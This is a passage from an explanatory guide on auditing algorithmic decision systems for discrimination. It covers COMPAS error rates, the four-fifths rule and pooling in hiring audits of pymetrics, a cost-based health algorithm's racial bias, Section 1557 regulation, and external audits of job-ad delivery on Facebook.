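These results show that some gap in error rates was unavoidable, given similar predictive values and different base rates. They do not show that COMPAS was fair, because the gap could have been a different size. If both races had had the overall predictive value of 61% and the overall false negative rate of 37%, the formula would give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That gap is 16 points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found. The rest arose because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

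The base rates are also questionable because they measure arrests, not offending. If police are more likely to arrest a Black offender than a white one, the true rates of offending are closer together than 51% and 39%, and a score calibrated to arrests overstates Black defendants' risk.

When the measures conflict, the auditor should look first at what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives everyone rated high risk a longer sentence. Under this rule, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve more time on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. The extra time equals the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the sentences were 6 and 18 months, it would be 12 × 0.214 using ProPublica's figures, or about two and a half months. Judges do not follow scores so mechanically, but the example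 shows that a tool with equal predictive values can still burden one group's non-reoffenders more. If a high score brought extra support instead, a false positive would do little harm, and the auditor should worry more about the people the tool missed.

Calibration is worth checking in either case. Kleinberg and colleagues call it crucial for a risk tool, since without it people with the same score carry different risks, but they add that violations of the other conditions may still matter. An audit needs to report both error rates and calibration to cover ProPublica's finding about the former and Northpointe's reply about the latter.

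### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have long used selection rates to assess hiring. Under guidelines dating from 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 for any group calls for scrutiny, a threshold known as the *four-fifths rule*. If the ratio is below 0.8 and the disparity is statistically significant, it counts as *adverse impact*. Adverse impact may lead to an investigation, but the employer can defend a hiring test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

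The EEOC plans to withdraw these guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency expected to issue the final rule in November, effective January 2027. Employers would then lose an officially approved method for defending their tests. Auditors would still need a threshold for deciding which gaps are large, and the four-fifths rule is the one they know.

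The rule's result depends on how common the favourable decision is. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1% of another has an impact ratio of 0.5, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. A benefits office that approves 99% of one group's claims and 90% of another's has a ratio of 0.91 and passes, even though it refuses the second group ten times as often. An auditor should therefore report the selection rates along with the ratio.

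A low ratio can also be luck. The usual check compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance alone would tend to produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate for the most selected group, s₂ is the rate for the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the employer treated both groups alike, *z* would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so auditors conventionally call a gap significant when *z* is 1.96 or more.

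| Applicants in each group | Selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 and 7 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 100 and 70 | 0.70 | 3.03 |
| 50,000 | 29,150 and 28,400 | 0.97 | 4.80 |

A ratio of 0.70 between two groups' selection rates could easily be due to chance with 20 applicants in each group, but is hard to explain by chance with 200. With 50,000 in each group, even a gap of 1.5 percentage points is statistically significant, though few people would call it large. This is why the test for adverse impact requires both a low ratio and a statistically significant gap.

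The ratio by itself is very unreliable in small samples. If 30 people from each of two groups apply for a job and every applicant has the same 50% chance of selection, one group will have an impact ratio below 0.8 more than a third of the time. The significance test filters out most of these false alarms, but it also misses real discrimination. If the true selection rates were 50% and 35%, a test on 30 applicants from each group would miss the gap about four times in five. A nonsignificant result in a small sample is therefore poor evidence that a system is fair.

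### How pooling misleads

Combining data from different jobs to enlarge a small sample can produce worse errors than the small sample would. For example, a company might use one vendor's algorithms to screen applicants for both warehouse and finance jobs.

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.71 (white) |
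| Finance | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.60 (Black) |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The selection rates in each job fail the four-fifths rule, and *z* is about 9 in both. The combined figures show no disparity because the warehouse gap disadvantages white applicants, the finance gap disadvantages Black applicants, and the two cancel. This does not help the applicants who lost out in either job.

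Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose one job accepts 60% of its applicants and another accepts 20%, whatever their race. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants choose the first job and 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose the second, the overall selection rates are 52% and 28%, an impact ratio of 0.54. An auditor who saw only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that the two jobs' algorithms discriminate. The overall rates would still be informative if the employer had steered Black applicants towards the job with the lower acceptance rate, which a job-by-job analysis would miss.

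### Four million applications to pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics shows how much pooling can hide. It covers 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, including banks, manufacturers and technology companies.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. Some clients receive finer grades, but the study used the 0.5 cutoff. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because a recruiter with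 about 2,400 applications per position is unlikely to look at them.

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is above 0.8. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers had also found nothing that called for scrutiny.

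Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because the US guidelines apply to individual jobs. They included only applicants who had reported their race and, following EEOC guidance, left out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants.

| Group | Positions analysed | With adverse impact | Group's applications going to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
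| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The last column gives shares of applications, not people. Of the Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position with adverse impact on their group. The researchers' press summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, mistakenly gives the 26% as a share of applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

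The 82 positions make up about a tenth of those analysed but received a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. This may be partly because a gap of a given size is easier to detect in a position with many applicants.

Grouping similar jobs hid almost as much disparity as pooling all of them. When the researchers combined positions by broad occupation, only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes, but one in six individual positions showed adverse impact on them. Guidance for New York City's law on hiring audits appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and employers in this way.

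Sex made much less difference, with seventeen positions showing adverse impact on women and one on men. But when the researchers divided applicants by both race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. That figure is not directly comparable with the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, because dividing people into more groups makes it more likely that some group has a very high selection rate, which lowers the other groups' ratios.

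The researchers expect their figures to understate the total, because most applicants did not report their race and many positions were too small to analyse. They could not determine why the disparities arose, whether the models picked good employees, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They also had no data on the employers' final decisions. Their results therefore show that many of the models produced gaps large enough for a regulator to investigate, but not that any employer acted unlawfully.

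### Testing many positions at once

An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will find some statistically significant gaps by chance. Even if two groups were treated alike in all 772 positions, a test at the 5% level would flag about 39 of them on average, in one direction or the other. Also requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove only some of these.

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to account for testing many positions. For each position, the auditor calculates a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system treated the groups alike. The auditor ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one ranked *k* with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The last p-value at or below its limit counts as significant, and so does every one ranked before it.

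If tests on five positions give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.30, the first four are significant at the 5% level without correction. A correction that compares the p-values, in order, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 leaves only the first two significant. It is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%.

In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82 (10.6%). The lower figure is the better estimate of how widespread detectable disparities are. The uncorrected list of 136 may be more useful to a regulator deciding where to look next, because the regulator can check each case and missing one may do more harm than an unnecessary inquiry. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement.

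### People whom every model rejects

All these measures compare groups, so they cannot show whether a system keeps rejecting the same individuals. Two groups could have identical selection rates while a few members of each were turned down everywhere. Such repeated rejection is more likely when many employers use the same vendor. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models were used to fill positions at more than one employer.

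Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of failure, the figure would be about 3%. Among those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected everywhere, although this is only about 21 of 522 people. The researchers calculated the expected share of people rejected everywhere, using the rejection rates of the positions they actually applied to, and the observed share was higher for every number of applications.

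Bommasani and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the 2022 study that sent fictitious CVs to 108 large US companies. There, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. They take this as a sign that the excess in the pymetrics data may be peculiar to screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 2022 study used invented applicants designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even employers that share no software would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without a measure of ability, the pymetrics data cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of these differences.

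The researchers also asked whether applying more widely would help. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and returned usable results for 939 people, each of whom received at least 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that had also assessed people with overlapping applications. Under this limit, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

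Discrimination law offers little help to people in this position unless they share a protected trait. Regulators are also unlikely to notice them, because the workforce data that US employers report to the EEOC contains only anonymous totals, so it cannot be used to track an applicant across employers.

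## Tracing a disparity to the objective

The researchers who audited pymetrics could not explain its disparities, and they had no independent record of which applicants would do the job well. An auditor with such a record can check whether a disparity comes from the objective itself by finding out whether the target means the same thing for every group.

### The procedure

1. Write down what the decision is for, in words its makers would accept, such as "give extra care to the patients who need it most".
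2. Write down exactly what the model predicts, such as "total medical spending in the next year, in dollars".
3. Find another measure of the purpose, one that the developer did not use as the target.
4. Compare the groups at equal scores, on the target and then on the other measure.

If the answers to steps 1 and 2 differ, the target is a proxy. Most targets are, so this alone proves nothing. Step 4 tests whether the proxy's errors fall more heavily on one group. With *R* as the score, *Y* as the target and *H* as the other measure, the auditor checks whether each of these holds at every score *r*:

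E[Y | R = r, group A] = E[Y | R = r, group B]

E[H | R = r, group A] = E[H | R = r, group B]

E stands for the average. The upper line is a calibration check on the target, and the lower line is the same check on what the operator cares about.

| Target at equal scores | Other measure at equal scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | No sign of a fault in the model or the target |
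| Equal | Unequal | The model predicts its target evenly, but the target means different things for different groups |
| Unequal | Equal | The model's errors happen to offset the target's |
| Unequal | Unequal | The model, the target or both are at fault |

### Costs and illness in a care programme

The best-known use of this method concerns the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. Many US hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these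 algorithms.

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had data that outside auditors rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its target, its scores and the patients' later health. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, with race self-reported. The algorithm calculated each year's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but the developer had excluded race.

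The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was at or above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information about them and considered whether the programme would help.

The programme was meant to help patients with complex health needs, on the assumption that those with the greatest needs would benefit most. The model predicted total medical spending. As another measure of need, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions.

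| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs were nearly equal for Black and white patients with the same score, so an auditor who checked the model against its own target would have cleared it. But Black patients at the threshold for automatic identification had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. Estimates based on earlier medical studies put the resulting difference in risk of death at 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for diabetes.

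The disparity arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less among those with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The hospital's data could not separate these causes, but an auditor can see that cost is a poor target without knowing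 which cause matters most.

Comparing selection rates would have been misleading because Black patients were sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those at or above the 97th percentile, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to reach it. By the four-fifths rule, the algorithm therefore appeared to disadvantage white patients.

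To measure how much the bias mattered, the researchers simulated a correction. They took the white patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The paper's abstract calls this the percentage of Black patients receiving help, but it is the percentage of automatically identified patients who are Black.)

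The 46.5% is better read as a measure of the bias than as a forecast of what a better model would achieve. The simulation swapped patients based on how ill they actually were, which a model would have to predict. It also swapped in only one direction, so it never brought in a sick white patient from below the threshold.

### Two equally ill patients

A perfect prediction of cost can produce this pattern. In a small example, patients A and B each have four chronic conditions. A's care costs $3,000 a year per condition. B cannot easily get time off work and misses appointments, so B's care costs $2,000 a year per condition. The programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, and the model, trained on past bills, predicts each patient's costs exactly.

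| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Predicted cost | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Actual cost | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Admitted | Yes | No |
| Conditions needed for a score of $12,000 | 4 | 6 |

Comparing the scores with next year's bills would show no errors. But at a score of $12,000, a patient like A has four conditions and a patient like B has six. A model that predicted the number of conditions would rank A and B equally, because they have the same number.

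### Comparing targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested how much the choice of target matters. They trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the data, all in the same way and without using race as an input. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. In the remaining third, they looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

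| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions selected nearly twice the share of Black patients as the total-cost model. It captured a smaller share of total costs but almost the same share of avoidable costs. Each target could seem a sensible measure of who would benefit, so a developer who compared the models only on predictive accuracy would have had little warning that the choice of target so strongly affected the racial makeup of the patients selected.

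The results for avoidable costs weaken the financial case for the original target. Care management programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wanted only to save money would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable costs, and would have selected more Black patients as a result.

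The researchers contacted the algorithm's developer only after finishing their work. The developer repeated the analysis on a national data set of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the same inputs and training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Racial Bias Infected a Major Health-Care Algorithm* gives the reduction as 86%, which doesn't match the paper's counts.

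This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the measured bias, since the target was what changed, but weaker evidence that the new model was fair. The new target included chronic conditions, which the test also counted, so some improvement was to be expected. A check against blood pressure or blood sugar would have been more independent. The 84% figure also comes from a test on records, done before the developer had put the change into its product. Retraining on a new target is one of several remedies, and it is possible only if someone has recorded a better target.

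### Doctors as a correction

Doctors had a chance to correct the algorithm, because the hospital asked them to consider every patient above the 55th percentile. They knew their patients and could see information the score left out. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with the groups four simple rules would have chosen.

| Rule | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
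|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random rule shows what would have happened if doctors had ignored everything except the score. The Black share of actual enrolment was less than one percentage point higher than under that rule. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but they report a p-value of 0.83 for the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. A model that picked the sickest patients from each band of scores would have raised the Black share by more than eight points over the random rule.

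The last column is at least as discouraging, because the enrolled patients accounted for no more of the hospital's chronic illness than patients drawn at random at the same scores would have. If doctors were looking for the sickest patients, they either did not find them or could not get them enrolled.

Enrolment depended not only on doctors but also on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. Doctors may also have chosen the patients they expected to benefit, who were not necessarily the sickest. The comparison therefore measures the whole enrolment process at one hospital and is little evidence of how reviewers elsewhere would do. It does show that a hospital cannot assume its doctors will make up for a bad target. A doctor who sees one patient's score cannot know that white patients with the same score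 tend to be healthier.

### When the other measure is biased too

The method depends on the measure chosen in step 3, which may itself be flawed. The number of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed. In the example, if doctors have found only three of B's four conditions, a model trained on diagnoses will still rank B below A.

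If, as is likely, Black patients with less access to care also have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at equal scores is larger than the measured 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The finding of bias would then stand, but the retrained model would look fairer than it is. Laboratory results are a useful cross-check because they do not depend on a doctor's judgement in the same way, although they exist only for patients who have been tested.

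In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) worked out more formally what an auditor can infer from imperfect measures. *Label bias* ("label" is another word for target) means that a proxy's relationship to what it stands for differs systematically between groups. A measure affected by illness, such as a bill or diagnosis, is unbiased if it does not depend on group among people who are equally ill. Cost fails this condition because of the $1,801 gap.

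Mhasawade and colleagues show that if people with equal scores are equally ill in every group, they will look equally ill on any unbiased measure of this kind. A gap on an unbiased measure therefore proves a gap in real illness. Finding no gap is less informative, since a noisy measure can hide one. In their simulations, a model trained on a biased proxy passed the test on that proxy but failed it on the true outcome. The failure also appeared on two unbiased measures, though it looked smaller on the noisier one.

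The logic reverses for a measure that causes the outcome. If a programme aims to prevent strokes, an auditor might compare blood pressure between groups at equal scores. Equal blood pressure would imply equal stroke risk, provided that group membership affects strokes only through blood pressure. This condition is hard to meet because groups may also differ in smoking or treatment.

A reanalysis of the hospital case shows how an auditor who trusts the wrong measure can make things worse. It used a synthetic data set of 48,784 patient-years, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, to train a model that predicted spending without race as an input. At equal scores, white patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. An auditor who looked only at costs would have concluded that the model scored white patients too low. Adding race as an input removed the cost gap at the 55th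 percentile but widened the gap in illness.

For example, patients A and B each have four conditions. A model given only the number of conditions might predict the average cost, $10,000, for both, and the programme would admit both. A cost audit would then find that people like A cost $2,000 more than predicted and people like B $2,000 less. If the developer corrects this by adding each patient's group to the model's inputs, the predictions become $12,000 for A and $8,000 for B. The cost audit then finds no error, but the programme no longer admits B.

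Mhasawade and colleagues' approach needs at least one unbiased measure, and they assume chronic conditions are unbiased. They leave open how an auditor could identify a biased proxy without such a measure. In practice, the best available substitute is several measures with different weaknesses. Diagnoses, blood tests and emergency visits are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so a gap that appears in all of them is hard to dismiss. Mhasawade and colleagues note that researchers have also documented biased proxies in child welfare.

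### Choosing the aim

Even with perfect measures, someone has to decide what the programme is for. A hospital could give places to the sickest patients, to those who would gain the most from a nurse's attention, or to those whose care would save the most money. These groups differ because a very ill patient may be beyond the programme's help, while a less ill one may need only a reminder to take medication.

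Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable, since the programme existed partly to reduce costs. The choice was also ordinary. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. A hospital that openly aimed to find expensive patients could reply that the algorithm worked, and the equal costs at equal scores would support that claim.

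Evidence can settle part of such a dispute, for instance by showing that total cost is a poor guide to the savings a programme can achieve, but it cannot show whether a hospital ought to put savings ahead of need. The study also did not measure which patients benefited from the programme, so it leaves open whether selecting by illness would do the most good. Making the operator write down its aim before anyone sees the results is still useful, because the operator cannot then defend a target by changing what the target was supposed to achieve.

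### Section 1557 and its status in 2026

US health regulation later covered tools of this kind. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under it that applies to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any method, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. According to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, HHS includes tools for screening, risk assessment and eligibility, a description that fits the care management algorithm well.

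The rule bans discrimination through such tools. Since 1 May 2025, a hospital must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of the tools it uses have inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the wording.

These duties depend on a tool's inputs, but the fault in the hospital's algorithm was in its target. The algorithm did not use race. A hospital would have had a duty to identify it only because it used age and sex, and a version without those inputs could have fallen outside that duty while doing the same harm to Black patients. The general ban would still have applied, but a hospital can comply only if it knows about the problem. *The Future of Algorithmic Nondiscrimination Compliance in the Affordable Care Act*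 (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) calls for audits of high-risk tools, standard guidance and attention to discrimination by proxy. It also warns that uncertainty about enforcement makes it hard for hospitals to plan.

That uncertainty has grown. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended it to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions, including the one on decision tools, remain in force. But on 23 July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the department did this without public consultation and that the change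 applies only to Title VI.

The duties in the Section 1557 rule therefore survive, but Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and it is unclear whether HHS would now treat an unintended racial disparity as a violation of either law. Patients cannot easily enforce the ban themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals may not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. Intent would be hard to prove in a case like the hospital's, where the algorithm's developer left race out and chose the same target as the rest of the industry.

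## Auditing job and housing adverts from outside the platform

Researchers studying who sees job adverts on Facebook rarely get the kind of inside data that Obermeyer and colleagues had for the hospital algorithm, so they have audited the platform by buying adverts themselves. They ask for an audience with similar numbers of men and women, or of Black and white users, and then read the platform's report on who saw the adverts.

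### How an auction picks the viewers

An advertiser gives the platform a text and a picture, a description of the audience, a budget and a goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible. Whenever someone in that audience opens a page with room for an advert, the platform runs an auction among all the advertisers who want to reach that person. On Facebook, the advert with the highest total value wins:

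total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let the platform bid for them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine learning at Meta, Facebook's owner, controls all three terms, and that advertisers cannot see any of them.

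Suppose an employer bids $2 per click for a job advert and asks the platform to show it to both men and women. If we ignore the quality score, the advert could fail to reach women in two ways.

| Situation | Viewer | Predicted click rate | Job advert's value | Best rival's value | Advert shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions differ | Man | 2% | $0.04 | $0.03 | Job |
| Predictions differ | Woman | 1% | $0.02 | $0.03 | Rival |
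| Prices differ | Man | 2% | $0.04 | $0.03 | Job |
| Prices differ | Woman | 2% | $0.04 | $0.05 | Rival |

Only men see the job advert in either situation, although the employer asked for both sexes and the auction has no rule about sex. Researchers have found evidence of both effects on Facebook.

### Competition for women's attention

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The website ran the same Facebook advert, "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries and aimed it at all adults. It offered up to $0.20 per click and later raised the limit to as much as $0.60 in 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones. An *impression* is one showing of an advert to one person.

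| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Men's excess | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

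Overall, men received 28% more impressions than women. An algorithm that had learned from clicks should have favoured women, because women of every age were more likely to click. Women were also more active on Facebook than men, so they were not harder to reach. The gap was no smaller in countries where more women work or go to school, which is evidence against the idea that the algorithm had learned local prejudice.

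The remaining explanation was price. Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching each group and found that women cost more to reach, especially at the ages where the advert had missed them most. This may be because women are more valuable to advertisers: in data from an online retailer, women who clicked on an advert were more likely than men to buy something. The STEM website paid almost exactly the same per click for both sexes, about 12 cents. This fits the price explanation, because an advertiser with the same bid limit for everyone loses the expensive auctions instead of paying more for them.

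Recommended bids are indirect evidence, because the website could not see which auctions it had lost. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test, varying one advert's daily budget from $1 to $50 and changing nothing else. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

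An employer who notices such a gap cannot easily close it. Lambrecht and Tucker tried a separate campaign for women, but the platform rejected it because US law forbids aiming a job advert at one sex. Publishing the code would not have warned a regulator either. The code would probably have shown an algorithm that keeps advertisers' costs down, while the disparity arose from what shops were willing to pay for the same viewers. Beyond Facebook, similar campaigns on Instagram, Google and Twitter also reached more men, according to the Lazaridis Institute's summary of the study.

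### The platform's predictions of relevance

Ali and colleagues ran different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, to isolate the effect of the platform's predictions. Other advertisers' bids then affected all the adverts alike, so any difference in who saw them had to come from their content. More than 75% of the people who saw an advert for bodybuilding were male, and more than 90% of those who saw one for cosmetics were female.

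The picture had the largest effect on the audience's gender mix. With only a link and a blank image, the audience was 48% male for the bodybuilding advert and 40% male for the cosmetics advert, and adding text and a headline changed little. When the researchers swapped the two adverts' pictures after six and a half hours, the gender mix reversed within an hour, although men and women kept clicking at about the same rates as before.

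This suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures itself instead of waiting for users' reactions. To test this, the researchers made five stereotypically masculine and five stereotypically feminine images 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square but a computer could still read the image data. Among US users, the invisible masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 58% male, and the invisible feminine ones reached an audience about 44% male. Viewers could not have caused that difference, because all the adverts looked the same to them.

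Ali and colleagues then advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. Facebook reports viewers' sex but not their race, so the researchers built an audience from North Carolina's voter register, taking only white voters from some regions and only Black voters from others. They could tell viewers' race from Facebook's breakdown by region, except for the roughly 10% of viewers who were outside those regions.

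The audience for the lumber worker adverts was more than 90% male and more than 70% white. For janitor adverts, it was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. Audiences for housing adverts varied less. An estimated 27% of the audience was white for luxury rentals, compared with 49% for cheap houses to buy.

These figures describe the researchers' own adverts, and adverts for the same jobs from other employers might reach different people. Facebook could also argue in its defence that it showed lumber jobs to men because more men were qualified for them, since US employment law lets employers prefer people who have a qualification the job genuinely requires.

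### Pairs of similar jobs

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to rule out that defence. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications but came from employers or industries with different shares of women.

| Job | Mostly male workforce | Workforce with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% women) | Instacart (more than 50%) |
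| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (car dealers, 18%) | Reeds Jewelers (jewellery shops, 62%) |

The percentages for the sales jobs are for the industry, not the company. The two adverts in each pair ran at the same time for the same target audience, with neutral words and pictures. Anyone qualified to deliver for Domino's is about equally qualified to deliver for Instacart, so qualifications could not explain a difference in who saw each advert. The researchers tested each pair on three separate target audiences, on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

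In all nine Facebook tests, women made up a significantly larger share of the audience for the advert from the employer or industry where more women work. On LinkedIn, only one of nine tests produced a significant gap, and it was barely significant. The LinkedIn results are limited evidence of equal treatment, however. LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from viewers' counties, and the county was missing for 31–44% of the impressions in one set of tests. Only a few hundred impressions remained for each sales advert, so a gap had to reach about seven or eight percentage points to be significant.

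The pairs do not control for interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart advert, in which case Facebook's prediction could be accurate. Imana and colleagues reply that a difference in clicks is not a difference in qualifications, so it may not be a valid excuse under US law, even if acting on it earns the platform more money.

The employer could still be responsible for the gaps because it had asked for clicks or applications, so the researchers repeated the Facebook tests with the adverts' goal set to reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of the nine tests. The advertiser's choice of goal can therefore make a disparity worse, but most of these disparities did not depend on it.

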